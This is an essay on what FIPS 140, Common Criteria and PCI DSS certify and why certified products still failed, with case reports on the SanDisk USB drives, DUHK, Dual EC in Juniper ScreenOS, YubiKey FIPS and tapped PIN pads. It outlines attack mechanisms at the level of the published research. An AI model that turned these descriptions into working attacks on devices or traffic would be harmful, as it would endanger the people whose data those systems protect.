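# Certified but insecure: what FIPS 140, Common Criteria and PCI DSS imply for conformance testing of AI interfaces

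## What the three regimes certify and how they do it

FIPS 140, Common Criteria and PCI DSS are three long-running schemes for certifying information security. FIPS 140, a US government standard that Canada also uses, covers cryptographic modules, which are the pieces of hardware, software or firmware that encrypt data and look after the keys. Laboratories use Common Criteria, an international standard, to evaluate IT products such as firewalls, smart cards and operating systems. PCI DSS, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, applies to firms that handle payment cards. The oldest scheme dates from 1994 and the youngest from 2004. Governments and card companies rely on these schemes for evidence that somebody qualified has checked a product or firm, because buyers can't take apart every firewall and banks can't inspect every shop.

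AI developers have started to build similar conformance tests. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to external tools and data sources, has automated tests that check whether software follows the specification.

Tests of this kind establish conformance, which means that prescribed checks show a product meets the stated requirements of a specification. Security is resistance to an adversary, who is free to try things that no requirement mentions. For example, a lock standard might specify the length of the bolt, the hardness of the steel, the number of pins and the force the cylinder must withstand. A laboratory could correctly pass a lock that meets all these requirements, even though a burglar can trip the latch by pushing a bent wire through the keyway, past the pins. The lock still conforms because the standard doesn't require it to resist this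 attack.

An assessor checks conformance by working through a finite list and asking whether each listed behaviour is present. Establishing security requires showing that no unlisted behaviour helps an attacker, and the attacker chooses what to try. Adding known attacks to the list can narrow this gap. A lock standard could add a bent-wire test, for example, and many items in the real standards are of this type. *SoK* (Patel, 2026), a study by a former Common Criteria evaluator, describes laboratory staff who spend most of their hours giving products bad input, such as broken certificate chains, oversized packets and wrong passwords, to see whether the products refuse it. These tests still cover only attacks that somebody had already thought to write down.

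In all three regimes, a certificate is a published statement that a named version or firm passed a defined assessment on a given date. The assessor is the laboratory, auditor or scanning company that carries out the assessment. The party under assessment usually pays the assessor, which gives the assessor a commercial reason to be lenient. The boundary separates what the assessor examines from what it assumes.

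### FIPS 140

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes FIPS 140 and runs the validation scheme jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* puts the number of modules validated since the scheme began at more than 5,000. Every US federal agency that uses cryptography to protect information must follow the standard, and NIST regards data encrypted with unvalidated cryptography as unprotected plaintext.

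Validation has two layers. The first tests the algorithms. NIST supplies inputs, such as keys and messages, the vendor's implementation computes the outputs, and NIST compares them with the right answers. An implementation that passes gets an algorithm certificate. This is pure conformance testing, since AES (the standard US encryption algorithm) has exactly one correct output for a given key and message. But a module can compute AES perfectly and still leave the key in memory for anyone to read, so the algorithm certificate is only a prerequisite for validation. NIST's *Validated Modules* warns that implementing an approved algorithm and obtaining certificates for it is not enough to meet the standard.

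The second layer concerns the module. The vendor defines its boundary, hires an accredited laboratory, and writes a public security policy that describes what the module does and how to operate it. The laboratory then checks the module against requirements for its interfaces, operator roles and authentication, physical protection, key handling from creation to erasure, and self-tests. While a module is at the laboratory, NIST has no detailed information about it and does not know when a report will arrive.

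Once the laboratory submits its report, it pays NIST a fee and the module joins a queue for government review. Reviewers read the report, send comments to the laboratory or the vendor, and finalise the certificate when they are satisfied. On 30 November 2026, NIST's *Modules In Process List* listed 181 modules at various stages. According to NIST's *Archived Notices*, the basic review fee for a new module in October 2018 was $8,000 at the lowest security level and $10,000 at the others. The vendor pays separately for the laboratory's work.

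The wait for a certificate is harder to dismiss. OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library used in many products, released version 3.5 in April 2025. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, puts the matching certificate in November 2026, about 19 months later. Firms that embed OpenSSL in their products must then package the validated build and qualify it for their own customers.

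FIPS 140 has four security levels, which differ largely in their physical requirements. Level 1 requires sound cryptography in ordinary production-grade equipment, and most software-only modules are at this level. Level 2 hardware must show evidence of tampering, for instance through seals or coatings. Level 3 hardware must detect attempts to open it and respond by erasing its keys, and operators must identify themselves individually. Level 4 requires a complete protective envelope and defences against abnormal voltage and temperature. The laboratory grades each area of requirements separately, and the overall level is the lowest grade.

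A FIPS certificate is much narrower than the phrase "FIPS validated" suggests. NIST's *Certificate #4282*, for an earlier OpenSSL module, covers two software versions, 3.0.8 and 3.0.9, and lists twelve tested configurations, among them Debian 11.5 on one model of Dell laptop. Under NIST's rules, a vendor or user can move a software module to a similar platform and keep the validation. The module's overall level is 1, although it reached level 3 for design assurance. The validation holds only when the module runs in FIPS mode, and it gives no assurance about the minimum strength of the keys that the module generates.

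FIPS mode, called approved mode in the current edition, is the state in which a module uses only algorithms and services that NIST has approved. Many modules also contain other algorithms for compatibility with older systems, and the laboratory does not validate those. The certificate therefore no longer applies when an administrator leaves approved mode, even though the software is the same. Newer certificates are limited in the same way. In November 2026, NIST validated the Go programming language's cryptographic module at level 1 when operated in approved mode, and gave no assurance about keys that users load into it from outside.

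A certificate normally stays on the active list for five years, though NIST introduced two-year interim validations in 2024 to work through its backlog. NIST can move modules to its historical list early if it withdraws approval from an algorithm they rely on, as it did at the end of 2017 with older methods of wrapping one key inside another. Federal agencies should not put a historical module into a new system, but they may keep using it in existing systems after assessing the risk themselves. They may not use a revoked module at all.

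The largest such retirement came on 22 September 2026, the date NIST had set for every remaining FIPS 140-2 certificate to become historical. FIPS 140-2 dated from 2001, and the Secretary of Commerce approved its successor, the current FIPS 140-3, in March 2019. The new edition takes its requirements from the international standard ISO/IEC 19790 and its test methods from the companion standard ISO/IEC 24759. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* describes few major changes to the technical requirements and many to the procedure.

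The move evidently went ahead. In its April 2026 overview, NIST still counted over 1,000 active modules. By 4 December the active list was down to 771 certificates, the oldest from December 2022, and OpenSSL's #4282 was no longer on it. Nobody had found a fault in that module in September. Its certificate lapsed because the rules had changed, and a lapse of this kind is not evidence that a module is secure or insecure.

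NIST attests that a laboratory tested a particular version of a module, and that this version, in approved mode and subject to any caveats, met the listed requirements at the stated level. The application that calls the module is outside the boundary, and so is the supply chain, for which the standard has no requirements. NIST also does not verify the vendor's description of the module that appears beside the certificate.

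### Common Criteria

FIPS 140 has one list of requirements for all modules, whereas Common Criteria is more like a language for writing such lists. Governments in North America and Europe merged their evaluation standards into it in the 1990s, and it is now also an ISO standard, ISO/IEC 15408. More than thirty countries belong to an arrangement for recognising each other's certificates. Each country that issues certificates has a national scheme, which in the United States is the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP). The vendor hires an accredited laboratory to evaluate the product, and the scheme reviews the laboratory's work. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more and the duration at months or years.

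An evaluation starts from the Security Target, in which the vendor states what the product is supposed to do for security and therefore what the laboratory will evaluate. Its functional requirements describe what the product does, such as encrypting traffic or logging events. Its assurance requirements describe what the evaluator does to gain confidence in those functions, such as reading design documents or repeating the vendor's tests. The Security Target also defines which part of the product is the Target of Evaluation. Everything outside that part belongs to the "operational environment", which the evaluator takes on trust. If a vendor leaves password checking to the customer's central directory server, for example, it becomes an assumption and the laboratory doesn't test it.

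A vendor free to write any Security Target could write one that is very easy to meet. The usual remedy is a Protection Profile, a shared set of requirements for a category of product, such as network devices or smart cards, that a vendor, a government or a technical community draws up in advance. If two firewalls conform to the same profile, a buyer can at least compare them.

For a long time, the most prominent part of a Common Criteria certificate was its Evaluation Assurance Level (EAL), a grade from 1 to 7 for depth of scrutiny. At EAL1, the evaluator tests the product's functions against its documentation. EAL4 adds a review of the design and part of the source code, and at EAL7 the vendor must supply a formal mathematical treatment of the design. The EAL measures how thoroughly the evaluator examined the claims in the Security Target, though people often read it as a measure of how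 secure the product is. The level doesn't depend on the number of claims, so a product with few claims can reach a high EAL.

The United States has since dropped EALs in favour of "exact conformance". A vendor who wants to sell into US national security systems must meet the relevant Protection Profile with no requirements added or left out, and the profile comes with test activities for the evaluator to carry out. Patel, who worked at a laboratory under the US scheme, describes two of these. In one, for a device that encrypts web traffic, the evaluator offers the device one cipher suite (a named combination of algorithms) at a time and watches the network to see which ones it accepts. In another, the evaluator changes a setting, reboots the device and checks whether the setting has survived. NIAP also requires a NIST algorithm certificate for every claimed algorithm that NIST can test, so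 one regime's certificate serves as evidence in another. The 2022 revision of Common Criteria wrote exact conformance into the international standard.

The model makes evaluations easier to compare but somewhat less deep. Every product in a category faces the same tests, so it is hard for a vendor to shop for a lenient evaluation. But the vendor also knows all the tests beforehand, and the tests have to suit the whole category rather than the peculiarities of one product.

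Vulnerability analysis is hard to script in this way, and it is the part of Common Criteria closest to a test of security. The evaluator searches for weaknesses and then tries to exploit them. The standard grades this work by the attacker the product should withstand, from "basic" attack potential up to "high". Evaluators place an attack on this scale by adding up points for the time, expertise, equipment, inside knowledge of the product and access it requires. At high potential, the evaluator plays the role of a skilled and well-equipped team. Patel explains that evaluations against a Protection Profile usually require much less of the evaluator, who searches public sources for known vulnerabilities that might apply, then runs penetration tests on whatever the search suggests, in the role of an attacker with limited time, standard equipment and public knowledge. Buyers may well expect more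 than that from "penetration testing". Because the method can only prescribe a process, much depends on the individual evaluator's skill and the days left in the schedule.

At the end of the evaluation, the laboratory writes a detailed technical report, which stays confidential. The scheme publishes the certificate, the Security Target and a shorter certification report. The certificate applies only to the evaluated configuration, the exact version and settings that the laboratory examined. Customers are supposed to reach that configuration by following the vendor's guidance documents. If the vendor later makes small changes, the scheme can extend the certificate to cover them with a maintenance report. Larger changes need a new evaluation. Under the international arrangement, certificates now normally expire after five years and move to an archive. Janovsky and colleagues collected 1,631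 active certificates and 3,725 archived ones.

The European Union has built its own scheme, the EUCC, on the same standard. The European Commission adopted it in January 2024 as the first certification scheme under the EU's Cybersecurity Act, and it has applied since 27 February 2025 in place of member states' national schemes. Its two levels, "substantial" and "high", differ in the depth of vulnerability analysis rather than by EAL. Private certification bodies may issue certificates at the substantial level, but certificates at the high level must come from a national authority or a body it authorises. Certificates normally last up to five years.

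The EUCC also attaches continuing duties to a certificate, whereas the older arrangement treats it largely as a record of a past event. A vendor that holds an EUCC certificate must keep watching for vulnerabilities in the product, analyse the impact of those it learns about and report to the certification body, which can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

When a Common Criteria scheme issues a certificate, it states that an accredited laboratory examined a specific version of the product, in a specific configuration, against the requirements in its Security Target, using the standard method, and that the scheme reviewed the work. Patel points out that the certificate does not cover features outside the evaluation boundary or the next software release, and does not mean that the product is free of vulnerabilities. A product can therefore be certified without any evaluator having examined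 the features its customers use most.

### PCI DSS

PCI DSS covers organisations, whereas the other two regimes cover products. The PCI Security Standards Council, which American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded in 2006, writes the standard, but the card brands enforce it through contracts with banks. The banks pass the obligation on to the merchants whose card payments they process. The standard also covers "service providers", which are companies that handle card data on behalf of others, such as payment processors and hosting firms.

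PCI DSS contains twelve groups of requirements, on matters such as network controls, encryption of stored card numbers, access rights, logging, staff training and security testing. Assessors have worked from version 4.0.1 since the start of 2025, when version 4.0 went out of use. The last of the new requirements that version 4 had postponed took effect on 31 March 2025. Version 4 also made the checklist slightly more flexible by adding a "customised approach", which lets a firm meet a requirement's stated objective by its own method. The assessor then has to devise tests for that method.

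The boundary here is the cardholder data environment, which consists of the people, processes and systems that store, process or transmit card data, along with systems that have unrestricted access to them. The assessment also covers other systems that could affect the environment's security. The firm determines the boundary, and the assessor checks it. Firms have a strong incentive to keep the environment small, because each system inside it costs money to secure and assess. They commonly do this by isolating the payment network from the rest of the business, which the standard allows and which is often good for security too. Much of a large company may therefore fall outside the assessment, on the assumption that the isolation works.

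How a firm shows conformance depends mostly on its size. Under Visa's and Mastercard's rules, a merchant with more than six million of the brand's transactions a year needs a full annual assessment. A Qualified Security Assessor, an outside company whose staff the Council has trained and approved, usually does this, though large merchants may also use employees with Council training. The assessor reads policies, interviews staff, inspects settings on a sample of systems, and records a finding for each requirement in a Report on Compliance. Most smaller merchants fill in a self-assessment questionnaire instead. The versions range from a short one for shops that outsource all card processing to a long one that covers nearly the whole standard. An officer of the firm signs the questionnaire, and often no outsider checks the answers.

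The standard also requires technical testing. At least once every three months, an Approved Scanning Vendor, another type of company on the Council's list, must scan the firm's internet-facing systems for known vulnerabilities. A scan fails if it finds a weakness that scores 4.0 or more on CVSS, the industry's ten-point severity scale, and the firm must then fix the problem and have the systems scanned again. The scans look for entries in existing catalogues, so they are conformance checks in the same sense as the lock laboratory's measurements. Firms under the full standard must also arrange a penetration test at least once a year. The tester may be an employee if he or she is independent of the people who run the systems.

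A PCI DSS assessment produces an Attestation of Compliance, a short form that the firm signs, together with the assessor if there was one. The form goes to the firm's bank, to the card brands or to business customers who ask for it. It serves as a certificate, although PCI DSS has no official one and the Council does not recognise those that some assessors issue. The firm pays for the assessment and the scans. No government body reads each report before it takes effect, whereas NIST does so for cryptographic modules. The Council reviews samples of assessors' work and can put an assessor company on probation or remove it from the list.

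An attestation lasts a year in practice, because the banks and brands ask for a new one annually. It means that on the assessment date the firm met the applicable requirements within the stated scope, as far as the assessor's sample (or the firm's own answers) could show. Many requirements involve continuing work, such as reviewing logs every day and installing critical patches within a month. An assessor who visits once a year has to infer from records that this work was done between visits.

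### The three regimes compared

PCI DSS has the shortest interval between assessments, which makes sense because a firm's network changes every week, while a hardware module may never change. It also has the weakest outside check on the assessor. Common Criteria is the only one of the three that lets the vendor write the security claims, and Protection Profiles exist largely to limit that freedom. In all three, the party under assessment helps define the boundary of what is assessed and pays for the assessment.

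| | FIPS 140 | Common Criteria | PCI DSS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object certified | A named version of a cryptographic module, in approved mode | A named version of an IT product, in its evaluated configuration | A merchant's or service provider's handling of card data |
| Boundary | The module; the application around it is outside | The Target of Evaluation, as set out in the Security Target; the operational environment is outside | The cardholder data environment and systems that could affect its security |
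| Assessor | Accredited laboratory; NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security review its report | Accredited laboratory; a national scheme or, under the EUCC, a certification body reviews its work | Qualified Security Assessor, trained employees or the firm itself; Approved Scanning Vendor for external scans |
| Payer | The vendor | The vendor | The firm under assessment |
| Duration | Five years, or two for interim validations; less if NIST retires an algorithm or an edition of the standard | Normally five years | One year, with external scans at least every three months |

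## Case reports: FIPS 140 validated cryptography that failed

In *OpenSSL and NSS are FIPS 140 certified. Is the Internet safe now?*, written while FIPS 140-2 was in force, the cryptographer Matthew Green says that validation removes the crudest bugs and keeps out bad algorithms. It also takes so long that the vendor's engineers will probably find other mistakes along the way. But it isn't a rigorous code review, and it won't uncover a clever backdoor or subtle attacks, such as working out a key from the time an operation takes.

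Five documented cases largely bear him out, although the errors got past validation for different reasons.

### Outside the boundary: encrypted USB drives

In late 2009, the German security firm SySS broke into several USB drives that vendors marketed for carrying confidential data. One was a SanDisk drive with a FIPS 140-2 certificate, according to SySS's *Kryptografisch sicher?*

The drives encrypted their contents in hardware, using AES with a 256-bit key. SySS bypassed the cipher by attacking the password check. CERT.hr's *CVE 2010 0224* records that SanDisk's drives left this check to a program on the host computer instead of doing it in the device. After the user typed the right password, the program sent the drive a string that unlocked it. Schneier (2010), in *FIPS 140-2 Level 2 Certified USB Memory Stick Cracked*, quotes a report that this string was always the same, whatever the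 password. SySS wrote a tool that made the program send the string after any password, and could then read everything on the drive.

In a sound design, the device needs the password to recover the encryption key, so a thief with the drive and the software still can't read the data. In these drives, the password only determined whether a program would send the unlocking string, and the thief could alter that program.

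NIST officials initially attributed the vulnerability to the software that authorised decryption rather than to the certified module, according to a statement in Route Fifty's *FIPS-certified USB drives have security flaws* (2010). They also said they were investigating whether the certification process should change. NIST had not revoked the certificates at that point.

NIST may have been too generous in placing the flaw outside the boundary, which would mean the laboratory did its job. The drive itself accepted a constant string as proof that the user was entitled to the data. NIST's *CVE-2010-0222 Detail* describes a similar fault in Kingston's drives, which used a fixed 256-bit key for access to their contents. A laboratory might well have noticed the problem if it had asked what the drive needed to unlock and where that input came from.

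According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cracked USB drives show NIST certification is not so secure*, Verbatim and SanDisk treated the problem as one of host software, issuing updates and maintaining that the hardware was unaffected. Kingston recalled its drives. The magazine describes all the affected drives as certified at level 2, but Route Fifty lists only SanDisk and Verbatim models as certified and Kingston's as uncertified. Validation failed to remove the flaw but probably didn't introduce it, because Route Fifty also mentions uncertified SanDisk and Verbatim drives with the same vulnerability.

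Schneier puts much of the blame on how people read the certificate. Level 2 meant that the drives used certain good algorithms and had some tamper resistance and tamper evidence. He argues that marketing departments encouraged customers to take this as proof that the product was secure.

### A flaw that the standard allowed: DUHK

Encryption keys are only useful if nobody can guess them, so cryptographic modules need a source of unpredictable numbers. Most use a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that expands a small secret state into a long stream of numbers that look random. Anyone who learns the state can predict the numbers that follow, including future keys.

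One such generator, ANSI X9.31, began as a 1985 banking standard and stayed on the FIPS list of approved generators, in various forms, until January 2016. It uses a block cipher, such as AES, with a key K that never changes. At each step it takes the current time T and a secret seed V, and computes three values, where E means encryption under K and ⊕ means combining two strings bit by bit:

- an intermediate value, I = E(T)
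- the output, R = E(I ⊕ V)
- the seed for the next step, E(R ⊕ I)

The output looks random to anyone who doesn't know K. But encryption can be reversed with the key, so someone who knows K can work back from the output to the seed by guessing the clock reading, which has few plausible values. Cryptographers pointed this out in 1998, but NIST's description of the AES version required only a key of the right length and didn't explain how to generate it. A vendor could put the same key into every unit it sold and still compute the algorithm correctly.

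In *Practical state recovery attacks against legacy RNG implementations*, Cohney, Green and Heninger (2018) looked for vendors that had hard-coded the key in their X9.31 generators, relying mainly on the vendors' public security policies. They called the attack DUHK, for "Don't Use Hard-coded Keys". Of the 288 vendors they found with validated X9.31 generators, 127 did not mention the key in their documents and 149 described an acceptable way of producing it. The other 12, with 40 product lines between them, described a fixed key in phrases such as "hard-coded in the module" and "statically stored in the code".

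These 12 are potential vulnerabilities, and some may be harmless. BeCrypt replied that the only fixed key in its module was for self-tests. Neopost kept its key in tamper-protected memory, which would make an attack difficult if each device had its own key. Cisco agreed with the researchers' reading of its document but could no longer find the source code. But some of the 127 vendors that did not mention the key may also have used fixed keys.

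The researchers could obtain the software of only one of the 12 products, Fortinet's FortiOS 4, which runs firewalls and virtual private network (VPN) gateways. Its security policy described the key as "generated external to the module", but every copy they examined contained the same key, a sample value that NIST had published for testing the algorithm. They showed that an eavesdropper who knew the key could decrypt VPN traffic within seconds, and an internet scan found more than 25,000 vulnerable machines. Fortinet released a fix in November 2016.

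The algorithm tests missed the flaw because the generator gave the right output for a given key. Cohney and colleagues note that testing the device from outside could not have found it either. The failure to catch it in the documents is harder to excuse, because the laboratories and NIST had descriptions of fixed keys. NIST told the researchers that laboratories had conflicts of interest because vendors pay them, and also mentioned the skill and workload of their staff. These are plausible causes, but I think the standard matters more than any of them, because a reviewer who noticed the fixed key had no explicit rule to cite against it.

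Janovsky has since automated this kind of search. *Insights from Automated Large-Scale Analysis of FIPS 140 Certificates* (Janovsky, 2024) uses misconfigured X9.31 generators as its example of a flaw that software can find by scanning security policies for suspicious phrases.

### A weakness in the approved algorithm: Dual EC and Juniper

Dual EC DRBG is another pseudorandom generator, which NIST standardised in 2006. It uses two public points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point on the curve by a number is easy, but recovering the number from the result is infeasible. From its secret state s, the generator computes sP to get its next state and sQ to get its output.

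Anyone who knows a number d for which P = dQ can predict everything the generator will produce, because multiplying the output point by d gives d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which is the generator's next state. Nobody can feasibly calculate d from P and Q alone, but whoever chooses the points can choose them so that they know d. Two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described the problem in 2007. In 2013, press reports based on Edward Snowden's leaks strongly implied that the US National Security Agency had engineered the weakness, and NIST withdrew its recommendation. There is no public proof that anyone knows d for NIST's points.

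Juniper Networks added Dual EC to ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen VPN devices, in 2008. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues (2018), in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, reconstructed what happened next from dozens of firmware versions. As a precaution, Juniper had used its own point Q instead of NIST's, though it never explained how it had generated it. It also meant to pass Dual EC's output through an X9.31 generator, which would have hidden the raw values an attacker needs.

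The second precaution never worked. The loop that ran X9.31 shared its counter with another routine, which set the counter to its final value before the loop began. ScreenOS therefore skipped X9.31 and released raw Dual EC output. In the same version, the random values that the device sent unencrypted at the start of a connection also grew from 20 to 32 bytes, which exceeded the roughly 26 bytes that an attacker who knew d needed.

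In 2012, an intruder replaced the Q in Juniper's source code and changed the expected answer in the generator's self-test to match. Juniper discovered the change in 2015. To confirm that the attack was practical, Checkoway and colleagues bought a Juniper device, installed a Q for which they knew d, and decrypted VPN connections from recorded traffic.

The laboratory certified ScreenOS with X9.31 as its random number generator and failed to notice that X9.31 never ran. This was an assessor's error as well as a weakness in an approved algorithm. The researchers suggest tracing each random value back to the function that produced it, or measuring which parts of the code run. Testing the output would not have been enough, because the output looked just as random after the intruder's change as before.

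An approved algorithm can also have a weakness that nobody planted. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies did not name the algorithms, so readers cannot tell from the announcement which validated modules, if any, are affected. They said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers.

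Validation tests whether a module implements an algorithm faithfully, so a validated module inherits any weakness in the algorithm. Such a weakness affects every correct implementation, whereas a programming mistake usually affects one vendor's products.

### A flaw in the compliant version: YubiKey FIPS

A YubiKey is a small USB device that holds keys for logging in to accounts and signing documents. Yubico sells an ordinary range and a FIPS Series. In June 2018, NIST validated the FIPS Series module at level 2. NIST's *Certificate #3204* (2018) lists firmware versions 4.4.2 and 4.4.4.

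FIPS 140 requires a module to test itself when it powers up. Yubico's *Security advisory YSA-2019-02* (2019) explains that in these two versions the self-tests left predictable data in the buffer that held random values for later use. The first operations after power-up used this data. Once it ran out, the generator refilled the buffer properly and the problem disappeared until the next power-up.

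The flaw weakened signatures made with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve method, more than it weakened RSA keys. Each ECDSA signature needs a fresh secret number of 256 bits, and up to 80 of those bits could be fixed. An attacker who collected several such signatures might be able to reconstruct the private key. An RSA key of at least 2,048 bits might contain up to 80 predictable bits, which Yubico did not consider enough for a practical attack. Yubico found the flaw itself and knew of no attack that had used it.

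Yubico's other products did not have the flaw, so customers who chose the certified version got the weaker device. The advisory does not explain why validation missed it. Probably the generator and the self-tests each worked correctly on their own, and the error was in the memory they shared, which checking outputs against correct answers would not examine. This was a programming error rather than a flaw in the standard, but Matthew Green had already complained that FIPS adds a lot of code to software libraries for a doubtful security benefit, and extra code gives programmers more chances to make mistakes.

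### A validated module that the product doesn't use

A sound module also protects nothing if the surrounding product doesn't call it. In the conference talk *CRYPTO*, Jon Green (2017) gives examples from his security work at Aruba, a network equipment maker. He considers it common for a FIPS-validated product not to use FIPS-validated cryptography.

One product contained a certified random number generator, but its developers appear to have used Python's ordinary random function instead. Wi-Fi equipment needs a random master key to derive the keys that protect broadcast traffic. Another product had a certified generator to make this master key, but its developers forgot to use it. That second product had passed a Common Criteria evaluation at EAL4+, which includes some source code review.

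A third group of developers installed a validated library but never switched on FIPS mode. They also left unapproved ciphers enabled in their applications' settings, and some of the applications would have crashed in FIPS mode. The vendor could still legitimately advertise the library's certificate number.

Some of these are ordinary bugs. In other cases, developers don't know all the places where their product uses cryptography, because it contains third-party code and several programming languages. Others know but find the change too much work. Replacing one library may not be enough, because disk encryption on a Linux appliance, for example, may use separate code in the kernel.

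Jon Green doubts that more FIPS code review would help, because these mistakes lie outside the core cryptographic functions. Product testing under Common Criteria would catch the unapproved ciphers. He thinks a security audit of the source code has the best chance of finding the rest. His examples are credible because he is describing his own industry's mistakes, but he gives no count to support the word "common".

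### The patch dilemma

Validation can also hinder repairs. When a vendor fixes a vulnerability, the certificate does not cover the new version, which must go back through the laboratory and NIST. In the meantime, an operator can keep the certified version with its known flaw or install the repaired version without a certificate. A private firm may be free to install the patch straight away, but a federal agency has a harder choice because NIST regards data encrypted with unvalidated cryptography as plaintext.

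Yubico found the YubiKey flaw in mid-March 2019 and released repaired firmware, version 4.4.5, on 30 April. According to its advisory of 13 June, the new firmware was still being recertified and the certificate for the old versions had been revoked. Agencies may not use revoked modules, so on this account an agency that followed the rules strictly could use neither the old firmware nor the new. Yubico estimated that it had replaced or was replacing most of the affected keys, so many customers evidently preferred a repaired device to a certified one.

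NIST had tried to shorten the wait a year earlier. *Reconciling Vulnerability Responses Within FIPS 140 Security Certifications* (Deboyser, 2018) describes a faster route that NIST adopted in May 2018, after two years of work with vendors and laboratories. It covers updates that only fix flaws in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known vulnerabilities, and that don't conflict with FIPS requirements. The laboratory checks a limited set of requirements instead of repeating the full validation, and retests an algorithm only if the fix affects it. The vendor pays no certification fee and doesn't have to meet guidance that NIST has issued since the original validation, but the certificate keeps its old expiry date.

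This is a sensible response to the dilemma, but there is little evidence of how well it works. Deboyser, who chaired the working group and worked for the vendor Thales, gives no turnaround times. The route shortens the period without a certificate but doesn't eliminate it, because a laboratory must still test the fix and NIST must still approve it. The flaw must also have a catalogue entry, and one that the vendor discovers privately may not have an entry at first. Yubico's repair went through "Scenario 3" of NIST's guidance, the general route for modest changes, although the faster route already existed.

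Cohney and colleagues suspect that the cost of recertifying products discourages vendors from updating their cryptography. NIST deprecated X9.31 in 2011, yet 997 certificates still listed support for it in July 2017, a year and a half after NIST removed it from the approved list.

Such delays may soon matter more. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the US government's call to adopt NIST's post-quantum algorithms as soon as possible. Adding new algorithms changes a module by more than the fix for one catalogued flaw, so the module probably won't qualify for the faster route. OpenSSL 3.5's certificate took about 19 months. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the middle of 2027, and a vendor that began a 19-month validation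 today would miss that date by a year.

### Mechanisms and rates

One well-documented case is enough to establish that a mechanism exists, and it can indicate which remedy would have worked. A wider boundary would have brought the USB drives' unlocking program under examination, but it would not have helped with Dual EC, where the algorithm itself needed replacing. A rule about generating keys would have addressed DUHK, but not a product that never calls its validated module. The list of mechanisms is incomplete. For example, it leaves out ROCA, a flaw in chips that held several certificates, because that belongs with the Common Criteria cases.

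These five cases can't establish how often validated modules fail. They became known partly because certification made the failures newsworthy. Nobody publishes an advisory when a module works for ten years or when a laboratory catches an error before validation. The closest figure to a failure rate here comes from the DUHK study, in which 12 of 161 vendors (about 7%) were affected, but that count is based on descriptions in documents and covers only one generator.

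The cases also don't settle whether validated products are safer than others. Uncertified USB drives had the same flaw as certified ones, while the YubiKey flaw affected only certified models. A proper comparison would require matching validated modules with known vulnerabilities across the whole market, and Janovsky reports that even this matching is difficult. In one of his examples, the vulnerability catalogue and the certificate refer to the same security chip but different firmware.

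## Case reports: Common Criteria products that were broken

These Common Criteria cases are ordered by the strength of the attacker the evaluators assumed, from weakest to strongest. They start with an operating system that evaluators examined for use among trusted colleagues, and end with chips that evaluators normally attack with the skill and equipment of a professional team. A break in one of those chips damages the scheme more, because the evaluators claimed to have examined them much more thoroughly.

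### Windows 2000: the wrong requirements

Microsoft received an EAL4 certificate for Windows 2000 in October 2002, after investing three years of work and millions of dollars, according to RCPmag's *Windows 2000 achieves common criteria security certification* (2002). Microsoft's *The New Common Criteria Security Evaluation Scheme and the Windows 2000 Evaluation* lists the evaluated configuration as Windows 2000 with Service Pack 3 and one further fix.

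Shapiro argued in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that an EAL4 grade means nothing to a buyer who hasn't read the requirements behind it. If a customer needs software that always paints the screen black, a vendor could write software that reliably paints it red and get that evaluated at EAL4.

Microsoft's requirements came from the Controlled Access Protection Profile, a general profile for operating systems. The profile assumed a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" that needed protection against accidental or casual attempts to breach security, and it explicitly excluded determined attacks by hostile and well-funded outsiders. TaoSecurity's *Thoughts on Recent Microsoft Common Criteria News* (2005) quotes a further condition, which the internet doesn't meet: any network must operate under the same constraints throughout and belong to a single management domain.

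Shapiro, who worked on operating system security at Johns Hopkins University, advised customers who wanted to stay within the profile not to connect the computer to the internet, use email or install software from anyone they didn't trust completely. Few customers used Windows that way. In August 2003, the Blaster worm spread across the internet and infected large numbers of Windows 2000 and Windows XP machines.

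Shapiro overstated his case when he wrote that an EAL4 evaluator doesn't have to examine the software at all. EAL4 requires the evaluator to examine part of the implementation. The definition that jim (2002) posted to a cryptography mailing list also includes an independent search for vulnerabilities.

Another objection was that the profile described the level of risk as "moderate", which sounds like more than the risk in an office of friendly colleagues. *Windows 2000 declared secure* (Shapiro, 2002) replied that the Common Criteria community had inflated its grades because it feared that assurance would look impossibly difficult. It also conceded that no more complete profile for operating systems existed at the time, and that commercial Unix systems were no better. The evaluators may well have done their job properly, and their certificate was true, but it had almost no bearing on how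 safe Windows 2000 was on the internet.

### PIN-entry devices: a requirement that the products didn't meet

Shops use PIN-entry devices to read a customer's bank card and take the PIN. Unlike the Windows profile, the rules for these devices assumed a criminal willing to spend money. Visa required a device to meet one of four conditions: defeating the tamper detection would cost more than $25,000 per device, or inserting a PIN-stealing bug would trigger detection, take more than ten hours, or cost more than $25,000.

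For *Thinking inside the box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson bought two models common in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme, for less than $20 each. Both had passed Visa's evaluation, but neither met any of the four conditions.

The Ingenico device had a switch to detect opening, a mesh of fine wires to detect drilling and a block of resin around its processor. But anyone could open the compartment at the back for optional expansion cards. The researchers pushed a bent paperclip through a hole in the compartment wall and reached the line carrying data between the bank card and the processor. The Dione device had no such compartment, so they drilled a 0.8-millimetre hole in the back and inserted a needle.

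In both cases, the line carried the PIN and card details unencrypted, and these were enough to make a counterfeit magnetic-strip card. The researchers repeated the Ingenico attack in a London shop for the BBC and captured a journalist's PIN without setting off the tamper detection.

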